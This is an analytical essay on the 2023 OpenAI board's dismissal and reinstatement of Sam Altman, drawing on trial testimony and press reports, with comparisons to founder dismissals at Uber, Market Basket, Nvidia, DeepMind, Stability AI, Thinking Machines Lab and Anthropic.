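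Most of the main participants have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They were recalling events from about two or more years earlier, and each had a reputation or a financial interest to protect. OpenAI's announcements and the participants' text messages were written at the time, so they are better evidence of who knew what and when. Much of the detail about Altman's campaign to return comes from journalists' interviews, some with anonymous sources.

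### The six directors and their doubts

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the dismissal | On the board after the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and seat | No, but returned in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chairman | Lost his seat | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it, then changed sides | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the website Quora | Voted for it | Yes |
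| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | No |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Voted for it | No |

Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and OpenAI had not replaced them. The four who voted against Altman would have been one short of a majority on a board of nine. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

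The three outside directors owned no shares and knew little about the company beyond what Altman told them. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people for her book *Empire of AI*, which the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 summarised in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). By Hao's account, the directors relied on Altman's reports and their own contacts, and the pandemic had interrupted the sessions at which staff could talk to them. Toner testified at the trial that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

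A New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, described a more serious omission. As McCauley left a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave the directors evidence from inside management. She later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had already complained in a September 2022 document, where she wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos and asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly. She had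 apparently shared the document with him, Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

In the autumn of 2023 the outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman. Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, put the whole collection at about 70 pages. They found many incidents in it that a reader might have dismissed one at a time, but none that was decisive alone.

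Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy left the memo's claims largely unchecked. Under cross-examination, Sutskever conceded that he had not spoken to several of the people named in it. One section accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through the company's safety board. Sutskever had never asked the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and in 2025 he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

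That October, Altman also fell out with Toner over a paper she had co-written. She and her co-authors argued that the release of ChatGPT had increased competitive pressure in the industry, while Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude. They also praised OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4. Altman objected that criticism would do the company more harm coming from a director. According to Hao, Altman then told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board. Sutskever checked with that director, who denied it and said she had not read the paper.

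This incident probably did more damage than the paper, because it suggested that Altman might misreport one director's views to another. Sutskever was not Toner's ally at the time. He testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her.

The directors considered milder steps than dismissal. Toner suggested setting Altman specific goals and reviewing them after 12 months, but Sutskever expected him to meet the goals without changing how he managed people. They also discussed taking Brockman off the board. They chose to dismiss Altman partly because they thought Murati was already doing much of the daily work and the company could carry on without him.

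### From the vote to the settlement

On Thursday 16 November, all four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told her that evening by video. According to Hao, she accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

On Friday Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Sutskever told him he was fired. OpenAI (2023) then announced that the board no longer had confidence in him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day. So did three researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

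About two hours after the announcement, OpenAI held a staff meeting. Murati read out an employee's question about whether something specific had happened. Sutskever said he could not give details and suggested people reread the announcement.

Altman flew home to San Francisco that day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The investor Ron Conway, Airbnb's co-founder Brian Chesky and the crisis-communications manager Chris Lehane joined by phone and video, sometimes for hours a day. Lawyers worked in a room next to his bedroom. Chesky passed criticism of the board to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Lehane urged an aggressive social media campaign. He has insisted that the dismissal was a coup by effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI.

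Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly that Sunday, Toner told the directors of a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic joined a later call and were excited by the idea, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. As he remembered it, none of the other directors opposed the merger, and Toner was the most in favour.

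OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that allowing that would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 his own answer was "definitely 'No'".

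By Sunday 19 November, the two sides were bargaining. Altman wanted the directors who had dismissed him to resign. D'Angelo was looking for an arrangement the board would accept, but Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him his proposal didn't work. Murati, who as interim chief executive still had some authority over staff, had meanwhile rehired Altman. The board published a statement standing by Altman's dismissal and replaced Murati that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

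Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Directionally very bad." When he asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, she told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit and didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the very capable AI OpenAI hopes to build).

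The letter became public on Monday 20 November. Its signers said they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati's name came first. About 500 people had signed at the outset, and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people with direct knowledge of the letter cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not independently confirm that every signer worked at OpenAI.

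Sutskever signed too, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Early that morning Murati had written to Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign" because he had signed. This was too optimistic, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining seats and were prepared to find out whether staff would really leave. Pressure from investors was growing. Thrive Capital led an effort to bring Altman back, Vinod Khosla called on Shear to quit, and other investors were considering a lawsuit.

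The three directors agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman. The news came out late that evening in California, when it was already 22 November further east. There is little public evidence of what finally persuaded them.

### What the directors got in return

Altman became chief executive again, and Brockman returned with him. Bret Taylor, a former technology chief at Facebook, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined D'Angelo on a three-member board. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. The departing directors won two concessions: Altman and Brockman would not sit on the new board at first, and an outside inquiry would examine the allegations against Altman.

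Altman had at first refused to return under what he called a "crazy cloud of suspicion". According to Farrow and Marantz, he then accepted the inquiry but helped choose the people who would oversee it. He texted Nadella to ask whether Nadella would agree to a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, "and then bret handles the investigation". McCauley later testified that when the board had earlier considered Taylor for a seat, she had worried about his deference to Altman. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

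Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a short summary. WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal and that the board's original statement had given its reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In its view, the directors had acted too fast and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval.

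The new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat less than four months after the settlement. It added three outside directors, set up a whistleblower hotline and strengthened the policy on conflicts of interest.

OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full findings. Farrow and Marantz reported that this shocked many current and former employees, and that some directors thought doubts about the inquiry might require another one. Altman told them he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, complained at the trial that the law firm had not told the public what really happened. She has four children with Musk, so she is not a neutral witness.

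Altman's side clearly won control, since he was still chief executive in 2026. He conceded an inquiry he would have preferred to avoid, but the departing directors could not choose who ran it or make anyone publish the results.

### How the story changed under oath

In November 2023, Sutskever looked like the insider who had turned on Altman, and Murati looked like one of Altman's most loyal supporters. But in March 2024, Isaac (2024) reported that Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before it dismissed him. Sutskever's deposition later showed that much of the written case against Altman depended on her.

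In testimony played to the jury in May 2026, Toner harshly criticized what Murati did next. Murati had told the board that she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner complained that Murati never told her own team how much her evidence had contributed to the decision. She said Murati had waited to see which side would win without realizing that her own actions would determine the outcome.

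Murati testified that she stood by her criticisms but wanted Altman back, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Someone can consistently believe that a chief executive misleads colleagues and that removing him this way would wreck the company. It is harder to explain why she led the signatories of a letter accusing the directors of incompetence while saying so little about the evidence she had given them.

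The trial also weakened the idea that Altman merely waited for his staff to get him reinstated. His texts show him discussing when the employees' letter should go to the board, though he testified that he came back at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people", as California Insider reported.

Five trial witnesses described Altman as dishonest, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. One former director who had voted to dismiss him spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Altman denied trying to deceive the board. The jury did not rule on these claims, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Sutskever, one of Altman's critics, still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His financial interest in OpenAI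 doing well makes his criticism of Altman more credible, if anything.

### Was this a safety-motivated faction?

The directors who have spoken describe problems with Altman's honesty and the board's ability to oversee him. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and she denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors (Fortune, 2024). At the trial she cited his lack of candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and complaints from two of his senior managers (Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

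WilmerHale likewise found that the decision did not come from worries about product safety, security or the pace of development. OpenAI was selling AI to the public, so it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Toner, who had no reason to protect OpenAI's sales, also denied that any single event had caused the dismissal, which makes the finding more credible.

Still, concern about safety seems to have affected how seriously the directors took Altman's conduct. Sutskever told another director that he didn't think Altman should "have his finger on the button", and wrote that Altman's behaviour was unlikely to produce a safe AGI. Several of the alleged deceptions concerned safety reviews, and the directors thought that Altman might one day mislead them about something far more dangerous than an ordinary product. Fortune (2025) described the original complaint as one about leadership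 and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the company had removed three directors focused on AGI safety, and that people working on it were losing influence. But he said he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes.

Toner and McCauley came closest to being a faction motivated by safety. They had no shares to protect and were willing to lose their seats, and Toner at least would rather have seen the company destroyed than abandon what she took to be its mission. It is harder to describe all four directors that way. Sutskever had supported removing Toner weeks earlier, and he opposed the merger with Anthropic that she favoured. No public evidence shows that D'Angelo acted mainly out of concern about AI risk. All four agreed that they couldn't trust Altman, and for at least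 three of them this mattered partly because of safety.

Lehane's story of a coup by effective altruists was therefore misleading. It helped Altman because it let his supporters discuss the directors' beliefs instead of his honesty, and the directors had published almost nothing that would have corrected it.

### Why the directors could not hold out

After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, the board had four directors. Sutskever changed sides, but the other three still supported the dismissal on Monday night. They had a majority and the legal right to keep Shear in office, so an explanation of their defeat has to cover why they stopped using that right and why nearly all of the staff opposed them.

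Money was an obvious reason for staff to want Altman back. Thrive was preparing to lead a tender offer for employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Its efforts on Altman's behalf gave staff reason to think the sale depended on him, and the sale went ahead after he returned. But anyone who left for Microsoft risked missing the sale, so for an employee who cared only about the money, signing the letter made sense only if the board was likely to give in. Checking whether people with more shares signed sooner would help test whether money motivated them, but nobody has published those figures. Sutskever testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his own stake, which Republic World reported was worth about $5 billion by November 2025.

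The best evidence for loyalty is that Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before there was a letter or a job offer. Hundreds of employees later posted hearts in support of Altman, or the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The phrase suggests that some were defending their colleagues and their work as much as Altman. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, predicted that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

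Because the hearts were public, people could also see who had not posted one. People who spoke to the Financial Times said that over the weekend staff put increasing pressure on Sutskever to change sides. The letter's rapid growth fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which each signature makes the next one easier, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that most people had already made up their minds and needed a few hours to sign.

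Some researchers held back from signing the letter. One OpenAI paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) had ten authors, and only five of them had signed when roughly 90% of staff had. One of the ten had already left the company. If each of the other nine had independently had a 90% chance of signing, the chance of five or fewer signing would have been less than 1%. But close colleagues don't decide independently, and some may have signed later that day. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, has also said that he refused to sign. These cases suggest that support was weaker among some safety researchers, and they show that employees could refuse to sign.

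Microsoft's offer made the threat much easier to believe. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, so they could leave without having to search for work. The offer may also have weakened the directors' best reason for holding out, because the same people would have continued their work at Microsoft without a nonprofit board above them. In the bargaining model, giving way is the better choice in that case. It is not known whether the directors reasoned this way, or how many of the 747 signers would have left.

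The first resignations and the executives' early opposition came before the offer, so it cannot explain them. The board's short statement may explain more of that early anger. According to Fortune (2023), the signers complained that the directors had given no evidence for their allegations. Employees had heard that Altman was not candid but not what he had allegedly concealed, and Sutskever told them nothing more at the staff meeting. Field described how the vague announcement led to a long list of conspiracy theories. A few verifiable examples, such as the safety review in India, might have persuaded some staff to wait. But the directors would have had to protect the people who had confided in them, and most of the memo was second-hand. Altman has also kept his job since the allegations became public, though by then the board supported him.

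Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. The directors had no detailed public case ready, no commitment from Microsoft and no interim chief executive who would defend the decision. They had reasons for secrecy, since the dispute over Toner's paper suggested that Altman might try to change the board first. But they could have prepared more without telling many more people, by asking Murati beforehand exactly what she would say to her staff and having a successor ready in case she refused.

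Losing Murati and Sutskever made all the board's other problems worse, because they were the two senior insiders who could have told staff from experience why it distrusted Altman. When both signed the letter, employees had good reason to think the case against him had collapsed, though neither had withdrawn their complaints. Sutskever may have signed to save the company, since he testified that its destruction would not have served the mission. Fear may have affected other potential witnesses. Someone with knowledge of the conversation told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had warned Murati that his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman said he didn't recall this.

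All of these pressures arrived within four days, so we cannot tell from this case alone which mattered most. Many employees might have signed the letter out of loyalty and because of the share sale even without Microsoft's offer, and fewer might have been willing to accept that offer if Murati had publicly defended the dismissal. The strongest evidence is that the directors were badly prepared and lost their witnesses' support, because participants on different sides agree on the main facts. The evidence about why individual employees signed is weaker, because hardly any of them have testified about it.

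### How it compares with shareholder contests

Shareholders who judged the dispute as they judge proxy contests would probably have favoured Altman. The directors were in the dissident's position, because they were trying to remove a leader most stakeholders wanted to keep.

| What tends to help in shareholder contests | What happened at OpenAI | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Poor results help those who want new leaders | ChatGPT was popular and investors wanted shares | Altman |
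| Friendly voters | The directors had the votes, but staff and investors supported Altman | The directors at first, then Altman |
| Modest demands | The directors removed the chief executive at once, and Altman then demanded their resignations | Neither |
| Presenting a full case before the other side | The directors spoke first but gave hardly any details | Altman |
| Support from named outsiders | Nadella, Khosla and others spoke up for Altman | Altman |

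The first-mover finding needs the most care here because dissidents in Yazhou He's study did better when they were first to publish a presentation of their whole case. OpenAI's directors announced the dismissal first but published no such presentation. Altman's advisers then spent the weekend explaining the dismissal to people who had heard no other explanation.

Modest demands may have helped more in reaching the settlement than they would have at the start. Altman gave up his board seat for a time and let D'Angelo stay, which probably made it easier for the other directors to leave. Toner's earlier idea of a 12-month review was a much smaller demand than dismissal and would have given staff less reason to revolt, but it would also have given Altman a year to find a friendlier board.

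The settlement also differed from most settlements in proxy contests because there was no shareholder vote to predict. The directors had to guess how many of the 747 employees who had threatened to leave would do so, and the people best placed to tell them, Murati and the other executives, wanted the board to resign.

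## Founder dismissals, walkouts and breakaways compared

Boards and investors routinely dismiss founders, mostly at small start-ups where few outsiders notice, although Altman's return to OpenAI made it look almost impossible. Researchers have counted these replacements and measured what happened to the companies afterwards. Their figures don't cover what happens when a founder fights back, so the evidence on that comes from a few well-known cases.

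### How often founders lose the top job

*Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (Wasserman, 2003) followed 202 internet start-ups and used event-history analysis to estimate how a founder's chance of losing the chief executive's job changed after other events. That chance rose sharply once the company finished developing its product, and again with each round of outside money. Both events are successes, which is the paradox in the title. A company with a product to sell needs different skills from one still inventing it, and new investors often get a say over who runs the company.

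An article by Wasserman in a Harvard Business Review (2011) collection covers 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter still held the job when their company went public. In *When Founders are Replaced*, Wasserman (2012) presented data to Stanford students in which half of the founders had been replaced after slightly more than four years. Boards started 73% of the replacements. If that proportion held at the four-year mark, boards had by then pushed out about 37% of all founders.

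Super-voting shares were much rarer in those years, so these figures probably overstate the risk to a founder who holds them, like Mark Zuckerberg. The figures apply better to labs whose founders have no extra voting power.

### What happens to the company

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) covers 11,929 venture-backed start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% had replaced at least one founder in an executive job. That is far below Wasserman's rates, probably in part because the companies were less than four years old on average.

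Start-ups that replaced a founder were 6 percentage points less likely than others to go public or sell at an attractive price, according to the *Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”*. But investors often replace a founder because the company is already in trouble, so the gap may have little to do with the replacement.

Ewens and Marx therefore looked for something that made founders easier or harder to replace without changing the company's prospects. They used changes in how strictly fourteen states enforced non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. Where enforcement became stricter, experienced executives found it harder to change jobs, so investors had fewer people to put in a founder's place. When Ewens and Marx used only the differences in replacement that came from these legal changes, the result reversed, and replacing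 a founder raised the chance of a good outcome by 42 percentage points.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. The standard error is 16 points, so an increase of anywhere from about 11 to 73 points would fit the data, and another version of the analysis gives 90. Effects that large are hard to believe when, in a similar sample that Ewens and Marx cite, three-quarters of start-ups ended up worth nothing. The direction is more credible, but it rests on the assumption that the laws affected start-ups only through the supply of executives. Strict enforcement could also make it harder to hire engineers, which would make replacement look more useful than it is. Ewens and Marx found no clear link between the legal changes and the total number of listings and sales in a state, which makes this bias less likely.

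*New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021), a Danish study of 4,172 start-ups, found that those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, although the survivors grew considerably faster. Who chooses the successor may matter too, since *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) links replacements by well-known investors with better results. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, the management professor Danny Kim argues that investors should be slower to remove founders, because most have the authority and vision to change a company from within.

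Ewens and Marx warned that employees loyal to a founder may leave when the founder is replaced. The OpenAI directors ran into this danger, which none of these averages show. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) found that the people who join a start-up in its first year are critical to its performance. The 42-point estimate also applies only to companies whose investors would have replaced the founder if they could find a good successor, and a lab with an excellent successor available may still lose its researchers.

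### Uber: a letter, then seven months of fighting

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in June 2017 although the investors who wanted him out did not have a majority of the votes. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had published an account of sexual harassment at the company. Other scandals followed, and Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber over trade secrets. By June Kalanick was on leave.

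On 20 June, two partners from the investment firm Benchmark brought a letter to Kalanick's hotel in Chicago. The letter, signed by five investors, demanded that he resign immediately. The New York Times reported that the five held about 40% of the votes. Kalanick had about 16%, and allies with large holdings, so he could have fought. But Uber needed these investors' support to raise more money, and he agreed to resign within hours.

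Uber had over 12,000 employees, and more than 1,000 of them then signed a petition for Travis Kalanick's return. No other company had offered to hire all the signers, and the board ignored the petition.

Kalanick kept his board seat and the right to fill two others. Benchmark sued him in August to take that right away. In September he filled both seats without consulting the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The board responded with a plan to abolish super-voting shares and tied it to a large SoftBank investment, which closed in January 2018. Benchmark then dropped its lawsuit. Khosrowshahi was still in charge a year after taking over, and Kalanick left the board at the end of 2019.

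The letter removed Kalanick in a day, but his opponents needed another seven months to secure the result. This fits Ewens and Marx's finding that replacing a founder seems to help more when the founder leaves the company altogether. About 38% of the replaced founders they could trace had stayed on.

### Market Basket: the same leader, dismissed twice

In 2014 employees of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, got their chief executive back without owning the company or belonging to a union. Two branches of the Demoulas family had fought over the business for decades. Arthur S. Demoulas and his relatives held 50.5% of the shares, and in June the board they controlled dismissed the chief executive, his cousin Arthur T. Demoulas. Among other things, the cousins disagreed about how much of the company's money should go to shareholders.

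Arthur T. was popular for paying well and keeping prices low. In July, warehouse and office staff stopped work, managers organised rallies, and the shelves emptied. Customers shopped elsewhere and taped their receipts to Market Basket's windows. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire helped with the negotiations. In late August, Arthur S.'s side agreed to sell its shares to Arthur T.'s for more than $1.5 billion.

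The majority owners could have kept Arthur T. out for as long as they liked, but their shares were losing value every week, and he was offering to buy them. OpenAI's outside directors had no stake to sell. Market Basket's employees also had the advantage that they could stop the business by staying away, without having to find other jobs first.

Arthur T. then ran the company for more than ten years, so his supporters won control. But the purchase left his three sisters with about 60% of the shares and him with about 28%. In May 2025 a board backed by the sisters suspended him, two of his children and several senior managers. The directors said he had resisted their oversight and was planning another work stoppage, which he denied. They dismissed him that September and asked a Delaware court to confirm the dismissal was valid.

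This time the shops stayed open and most customers kept coming. Arthur T. had the same reputation as before, and many of the same people worked for him, so his popularity can't explain the difference. The 2025 board had two advantages that the 2014 board lacked. Before anyone walked out, it had suspended some of the managers who might have organised a walkout. It also had the support of sisters who had been on his side in 2014, which made it harder to present the dispute as greedy relatives attacking a generous employer. We can't tell which advantage mattered more.

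### Nvidia: what changed the board's mind in six days

Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI labs use to train their models. Its co-founder Jensen Huang had run it for 33 years but owned only about 3.61% of the shares, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), so he did not have the votes to protect himself.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, recounted that on Sunday 8 November 2026 the board said it would investigate Huang's relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy. PBS News reported in December that Huang disputes this description of her. There were also reports of an affair with an Nvidia executive. On Thursday the company announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and director. The chief financial officer,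 Colette Kress, took over temporarily, and Harvey Jones became chairman. Huang was chief executive and a director again eleven days later.

Investors, employees, other technology executives and the US government all wanted Huang to return, and the order of events helps to separate their effects. Nvidia's shares fell more than 10% before the market opened on the day of the announcement. By 15 November, more than 150,000 people had signed an open letter asking for his reinstatement, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). The organisers said that over 7,500 of them worked at Nvidia, which would be only about a fifth of the workforce the company had reported in early 2025, but nobody could verify the signatures. On 17 November Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, so the first fall in the shares and the letter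 had not been enough to secure his return.

The shares then fell sharply that week, along with those of other AI companies. Technology founders kept up their campaign. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, quoted the investor Paul Graham complaining that everyone in technology thought the board was wrong except the directors, who "are not in tech". This was unfair to at least Jones, who had run Synopsys, which makes chip-design software.

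Over the weekend of 21 November, government officials planned how to get Huang back and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board. Trump also joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for Huang, according to a Semafor report cited in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). Hours later, on 23 November, Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to reinstate him.

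Trump told CNBC that his intervention was "very important", as quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026). He had an obvious interest in taking credit, but Nvidia also said that it had relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government" in concluding that Huang posed no national security risk, and a company has little reason to invent such an admission. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* likewise concluded that Trump's part was decisive, after days of demands from shareholders and staff.

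The most serious doubt about Huang concerned national security. Unlike the other campaigners, government officials could tell the board that there was no danger, although federal investigations were still under way. The government also controls which chips Nvidia may export, so its goodwill matters a great deal to the company.

The market still mattered, partly through its effect on the president. Asked by a reporter whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, Trump answered "Probably so" but said he had thought more about the long term (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). The shares rose about 34% by midday on the day Huang returned. None of the directors has publicly explained what changed their minds, so another week of falling prices might have been enough without Trump.

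The directors kept more power than OpenAI's directors had. Jones remained chairman, and a committee of independent directors continued to investigate Huang. The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer. Huang will count as having won control only if he is still in charge in November 2027.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google without leaving

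Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. Its founders, including chief executive Demis Hassabis, later spent years negotiating for more independence. They wanted a separate legal structure, possibly like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed and that DeepMind's managers had told staff that April.

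DeepMind's founders could not outvote Alphabet, Google's parent, because it owned all the shares. They could have resigned, and many researchers might have followed, but they would have had to leave their models and computing resources behind. DeepMind also depended on Alphabet's money. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet forgave it a debt of £1.1 billion. A new company would have needed another backer willing to pay bills of that size for years.

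Hassabis stayed and later gained influence in another way. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put him in charge of the combined unit. He got more researchers and computing power, but Alphabet can still replace him, so this was at best a partial consolation for a leader whose main worry was who would control the technology.

### Stability AI and Thinking Machines Lab

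Emad Mostaque, the founder of the British image-generation company Stability AI, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, although he said he held a majority of the votes. One large investor, Coatue, had called for his resignation the previous autumn. The company was running out of money to pay for computing, and the researchers behind its best-known model, Stable Diffusion, were leaving. Several of them soon founded a competitor, Black Forest Labs.

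Mostaque said that he was leaving to work on decentralised AI. Press accounts attributed his departure more to investors' anger and the shortage of cash. Both explanations may be true, because a founder can keep the legal right to run a company after the job has stopped being attractive. In June 2024 new investors put money in, creditors forgave debts, and Prem Akkaraju became chief executive. He still held the job a year after Mostaque's departure.

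Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and the company raised $2 billion that July. The Information had reported that her vote on the board would outweigh all the others combined. In January 2026, two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left for OpenAI with another senior researcher, Sam Schoenholz. According to press reports, they had challenged her over the company's direction and wanted Zoph to have more control of technical decisions. Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, and about an hour later OpenAI announced that it was hiring all three. Accounts differ on whether Zoph was already leaving when Murati dismissed him.

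The three had an excellent place to go. But Murati had the votes and was willing to let them leave, so they got new jobs but not control. Several other employees left soon afterwards, which damaged the company. A group small enough to replace can leave easily and still have little power over the people who stay.

### Anthropic: leaving instead of fighting

Anthropic's founders provide the best argument for leaving. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in December 2020, was its vice-president of research and had led the work on GPT-3, then its largest language model. His sister Daniela and five other colleagues co-founded Anthropic with him the next year, and more OpenAI staff joined them.

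Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left with him to found Anthropic had a lot of influence over research at OpenAI but could not choose its leaders. Ilya Sutskever's 2025 deposition indicates that Amodei had tried to change this by seeking to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman dismissed, and that Altman neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. Much of what Sutskever knew about such disputes was second-hand, however. Amodei gave a different account of the break in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He stressed trust in the leaders' motives, and said it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision when you could pursue your own. He said that neither Microsoft's investment nor commercial products as such were the reason he left.

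Leaving gave the group final say over a lab, including what it researched, when it released models and how safety rules were written into its charter. They raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million the next year, enough at the time to train competitive models. They had Claude in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, a delay they probably could not have won at OpenAI.

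The main objection is that a second ambitious lab made everyone hurry. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by saying that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's executives had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's restraint with Claude did not prevent the race it was meant to avoid, because just having a competitor alarmed OpenAI. Anthropic's founders also took much of OpenAI's safety expertise with them. If they had stayed, the directors who dismissed Altman might have had more senior insiders willing to explain the decision to staff.

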